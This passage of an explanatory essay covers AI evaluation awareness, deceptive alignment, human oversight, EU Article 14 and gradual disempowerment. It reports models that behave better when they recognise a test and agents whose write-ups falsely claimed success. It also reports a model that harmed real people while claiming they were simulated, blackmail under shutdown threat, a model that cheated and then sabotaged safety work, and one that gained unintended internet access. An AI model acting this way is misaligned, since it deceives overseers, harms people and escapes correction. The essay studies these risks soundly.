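A developer who can't predict what training will produce can test the result, which works well if the system behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. In CoinRun, the researchers only had to move the coin and watch, because the agent couldn't recognize a test.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

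To see why this weakens the evidence, compare two imaginary models. One has learned to behave well. The other has learned to behave well in tests, and gives in to half of all temptations when it doesn't think it is in one. If the second model recognises 96 percent of tests, its chance of passing any one of them is

0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98.

A bad model that recognises 96 percent of its tests will pass fifty independent tests in a row about 36 percent of the time. If it recognised none of them, its chance of passing all fifty would be about one in a quadrillion, so fifty clean results would almost rule out a bad model. With 96 percent recognition, the same results reduce the odds that the model is bad rather than good by less than a factor of three.

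The real figure is less damning than this arithmetic suggests, because a model can consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is, and neither has to change what the model does. A model that suspected a test everywhere, including in real work, might behave well everywhere. The concern depends on whether the model behaves differently in tests than in real work, and the evidence on that is limited but worrying.

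peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a task where it was prone to cheat. It took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. With one added line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and its author calls it very tentative. Still, it complicates the low cheating rate, about 10 percent on average, that the author's own group measured for Fable 5.2 across a benchmark it is building, since some of that good conduct may depend on the model recognising a test.

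Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that awareness of being tested affects their choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked this awareness to a choice the model made in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse. In an earlier case, awareness seemed to improve a model's behavior. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, recalls in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero for misalignment in Anthropic's tests, which he attributes to the model noticing that it was being tested.

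A system can fail in this way without scheming. If training rewards good conduct mostly in situations that look like tests, then "behave well" and "behave well when this looks like a test" earn the same score, just as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did. Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse possibility, *deceptive alignment*, in which a system with some other goal understands its training well enough to follow the designers' objective for the time being, so that training doesn't change its own goal. Both systems would pass the same tests, but only the deceptive one would have a reason to look for ways around them.

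Models' awareness of tests also makes their bad behaviour harder to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which an Anthropic model acted against real people during an AISI security test. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in cases where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend that testers count misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that nothing is real.

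Newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Developers can't read a model's goals directly, so they have to guess. Lindsey's team has moved towards inspecting models' internal activity partly for this reason, since capable models increasingly think without writing their thoughts down.

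### Laboratory findings and real products

Milton Mueller thinks critics greatly overstate the importance of laboratory results. He thinks models misbehave in tests because experimenters give them conflicting instructions, and that nothing similar happens in real products. The blackmail scenarios partly fit his description. Their designers gave the model a strong goal, threatened it with shutdown and left compromising information within reach. Kutasov and colleagues themselves suspect that the model treated the setup as the opening of a dramatic story.

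But conflicting instructions can't be the whole explanation, because how the model handled the conflict also depended on its training. When Kutasov and colleagues changed only the training and kept the scenarios the same, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists AISI's own incident among several in which agents did things their operators had not intended. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. Mueller could fairly answer that these events took place in tests and research, not in the products customers were using. The problems reported in ordinary work are milder. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents whose write-ups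 convinced reviewers that they had accomplished something when they hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for exactly that kind of cheating. This is one user's experience and doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but it involves the kind of work people now pay AI to do.

### How close the goal has to be

Other defenders accept that learned goals will differ from the intended ones but doubt that this has to end badly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), argues that an AI with strange motives can still be safe if it behaves safely on the inputs that matter. On this view, engineers need a system that won't seize power or resist correction in the situations it will actually face, even if its goals wouldn't hold up in every imaginable one. The CoinRun agent met that standard as long as coins stayed at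 the end of the level.

This lowers the standard considerably, and the results on training variety suggest that developers can often meet it for situations they know about. But, as Carlsmith recognises, the inputs that matter most include real opportunities to escape human control, and developers can't safely give a powerful system one of those to see what it does. Good behaviour has to carry over from cases people can test to cases they can't, which is less certain if the model can tell the two apart.

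In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, asks how far an AI's goals must differ from people's before the difference does serious harm. She points out that people's values also differ from each other, usually without catastrophe. She also doubts that an AI's learned version of human values must be badly wrong just because nobody can write those values down. Image generators learned from examples to produce convincing human faces, although no one could have written rules that define a face.

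Her case has grown stronger since then, because language models have become better at grasping what everyday requests leave unsaid. But people can spot a flaw in a generated face by looking at it, whereas they can only infer a learned goal from how the system behaves in the situations that arise. A small fault in training can also leave a large gap between the intended goal and the learned one. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, a model that learned to cheat at programming went on to sabotage safety work. The harm from a gap also depends on what the system has the power to do and whether someone is in a position to stop it.

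## Human approval, and how a society could lose control gradually

Someone who is supposed to stop a faulty AI system needs enough time to examine its proposals, enough information to judge them, the authority to refuse them, and a reason to use that authority. If employees have to explain the delay to a manager when they refuse, but can put part of the blame on the system when they approve a mistake, most will usually approve.

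### Time to understand

Wiener's central argument in the 1960 article that Samuel disputed was that people's understanding of a machine has to keep pace with what the machine does, because criticism that arrives after the damage is useless. In the same way, a driver with working brakes can still hit a wall by reacting too late.

Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner could go bankrupt, with a vast stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the factory on any day of those six months, but wouldn't have known there was a reason to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work well but the patient can't stand, for lack of information about the body's position.

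Daily inventory figures would have saved this owner. Automatic stops can help too, as when stock exchanges halt trading after prices fall by a set amount because no official could react fast enough. But someone has to decide in advance what to measure and when to stop, which is again the problem of stating what people want. For example, an alarm that tracks unsold bottles won't go off if the factory is poisoning a river.

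A reviewer who works eight hours without a break has 480 minutes. If an AI system sends the reviewer 100 decisions, each gets 4.8 minutes, perhaps enough to read a short file. If it sends 5,000, each gets 5.76 seconds. Spending 4.8 minutes on each of the 5,000 would take 50 reviewers.

An employer could instead have one person look closely at 100 of the 5,000 decisions. If 1 percent of the decisions are wrong, there are 50 errors, and a random sample of 100 will contain one of them on average. To find more, the reviewer needs something to pick out the doubtful cases, and at this volume it will probably be another program. That can work well if the second program has different weaknesses from the first, but the reviewer will then see only the errors that the second program flags.

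### What happens when people check machines

Extra time doesn't guarantee that people will check a machine's output well. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept that output without checking it enough. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested for it in 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. A randomly chosen half saw sound recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

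The doctors who received sound AI advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those who received some faulty advice scored 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors were a weak safeguard against the AI's mistakes, even though they had 12.5 minutes per case, relevant expertise and the freedom to ignore its advice. The experiment was small, and it compared good AI advice with bad, so doctors might still do better with AI than without it.

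*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 paper by Ben Green, surveyed 41 such policies and compared what they expected of people with research on how people actually use algorithms. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them. He also thought the policies could do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. He proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the decision.

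People sometimes catch the machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a computed risk score before deciding whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In those cases, human review led to better decisions than following the tool would have.

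The staff probably managed this because they could weigh the score against other information, including the caller's account. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone fits that explanation. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to hurt performance when the AI was better at the task and to improve it when people were better. The robot in the off-switch game had reason to defer to people under much the same condition.

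As AI improves, then, human review will add less accuracy on many tasks, and employers will have a respectable reason to drop it. But a human veto also keeps decisions answerable to somebody, which an experiment that counts correct answers doesn't measure.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring or policing. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Where a system identifies people remotely, by their faces for example, two people must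 separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules address overseers' information and authority better than their time and incentives. Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision, and an overseer with full legal authority may still face pressure from a boss to avoid delays. Awareness of automation bias is also only a modest safeguard, judging by how the doctors in Pakistan performed after their course.

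Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that already have their own safety rules.

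### From one decision to a society

Wiener also noticed the reverse of the bottle factory, in which a person takes part in a process much slower than a human life, such as political history, and can observe only a fraction of it. One such process would be *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out how this could happen.

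Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that large institutions serve people reasonably well, both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to do the work. They think this need for workers matters more than it appears to, and that we overlook it "because we have never seen its absence".

In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. AI might be able to do the new tasks as well. Wages would then disappear, along with the spending that guides what firms make, and workers could no longer threaten employers with a strike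 if the employers could carry on without them. People might still live comfortably on dividends or state payments while a growing share of the economy served the AI industry's own needs. In a worse case, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way, because ideas and customs needed human minds to carry them. Harmful ideas have often spread, but a doctrine that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their communities. This limit weakens if AI systems produce and spread much of a society's culture. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the persona after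 a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it. AI can also compete for people's attention and affection, since a companion program never loses patience.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies and had automated its police would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. The closest thing to evidence for this is the *rentier state*, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue and tends to be less responsive to its people. There are exceptions such as Norway, which grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. But Norway's democracy was stable before the oil was found, and the country still needs its people to work and pay taxes.

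Competition explains why people might accept this. A company that pays 50 reviewers to check 5,000 decisions has to compete with one that pays no reviewers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that firms which insist on strict human oversight will fall behind and may go out of business. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. The organisations most willing to delegate would grow, and the cautious ones would gradually lose influence over what counts as normal practice.

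When people lose influence in one area, they also lose some of it in the others. A company that has grown rich through automation can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion. Even a remedy can weaken people's influence. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still meet their basic needs, but they rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

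A society could lose control gradually without any AI being hostile. Imagine that a freight company tells its AI to cut costs, and the AI replaces the dispatchers. The company then asks the AI to write a submission to the government opposing a tax on automation, and the AI writes a good one. A minister asks another AI for a fair summary of all the submissions and receives one. Most of the submissions come from companies like this one, because the dispatchers' union no longer has any members. The dispatchers have lost their jobs and then much of their say over the law, even though each AI did what its owner asked and each owner could have switched it off at any time.

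Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift in this way while each AI "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". People could lose control without a takeover, or any particular day on which it happened. This could happen even if a developer solved the problems of misspecified objectives and inner misalignment by writing a perfect objective and training a system that adopted it.

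### Whether people would push back

Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing a gradual loss of control would not be enough for people to stop it if every institution they might use to resist were under the same pressure. They also don't trust checks and balances to work by themselves, because the influence one institution has over another can be used against people as easily as for them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes.

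Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a more thorough objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process. People appear in them as "relatively static onlookers", although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke looms in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who won rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also thinks AI would develop differently under Europe's labour protections than under the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy, which makes a mixture of outcomes more likely than a "global and permanent" loss of influence.

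Jedlička calls one possible reaction a *social singularity*, a break in the life of a society caused by expecting very advanced AI rather than by its arrival. If enough people believe that AI will disempower them, they may force companies to develop it differently and so keep the prediction from coming true.

This is a good argument against a smooth and inevitable loss of control, but it leaves open whether resistance would succeed. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, that a failed revolt can entrench the existing order, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. The screenwriters could bargain because the studios needed scripts, and AI might remove that kind of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues, writing before Jedlička, expected that a state with advanced AI might predict and suppress unrest before it had much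 effect. Resistance therefore has its best chance while employers and governments still need people, which may be before most people have suffered much harm.

Differences between countries help somewhat, since one country can learn from another's mistakes. But they also give each government a rival to worry about, which is one of the pressures to delegate to AI.

Defenders of the claim that humans will stay in control also reply that if AI systems are obedient, ordinary people will have them too. An assistant could read every bill before a parliament, warn its owner about a clause that weakens tenants' rights, and help thousands of tenants respond together. Until now, mainly companies, governments and the rich could afford that sort of help, so AI might well make citizens more powerful.

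Kulveit and colleagues note that when AI does much of the governing, people may need still more AI to review it, but this is only a partial answer. Good advice also doesn't give people leverage. An assistant can explain to a dispatcher what is happening and draft an excellent protest, but it can't make the freight company need a dispatcher, and the company can run far more copies of the same assistant. A vote, however, counts the same whatever the voter's wage, so obedient AI should help people most where the law still gives them formal power. How much this protects them depends on whether they use that power to keep it.

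The record from late 2026 is mixed on whether voters and law can act in time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for government oversight of AI development on 12 September, and other AI leaders backed him. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's appeal. Eleven weeks is a short time for a legislature, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that calls for restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington prepares to shift. The European Union passed a law, but then delayed the part about overseers by at least 16 months for most of the systems it covers.

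Amodei's proposals of 30 November include a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. This would directly address Wiener's worry by making the machines wait for people. Anthropic is starting with an experimental 14-day wait.

Kulveit and colleagues expected AI companies to resist some regulation in order to protect future profits, so the largest companies' requests for regulation count somewhat against the group's account. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, sees a profit motive in these requests too. VandeHei and Allen report that he calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big companies can absorb the costs of such rules and small ones can't. Both Sacks and Kulveit's group worry about companies shaping the law to suit themselves, but Sacks takes this as a reason to have fewer rules.

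### OpenAI's proposed limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. The statement is mostly about what should happen, but it also warns that even if developers manage to build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen). Altman and Brockman, who run a company that is trying to build such systems, therefore reject the inference that humans will stay in control if AI has good goals.

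An AI whose goals exactly matched people's might produce excellent outcomes for them using methods nobody could understand, and people would not know when to stop it.

The statement proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. To measure progress, OpenAI favours *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next, its perplexity is

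exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and at one half it would have a perplexity of 2. The score is hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text and divides it into tokens in the same way. But no score obviously corresponds to human intelligence, and two models with equal scores may differ greatly in what they can do once they have tools, time to reason or thousands of copies working together.

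According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible place to start, but the statement doesn't give a figure for this threshold, name anyone to check that companies respect it, or say what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little harsh, because the leaders of a major AI company have accepted in principle that they should sometimes stop. But OpenAI says that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and without enforcement any company that respected a limit would risk falling behind competitors that didn't.
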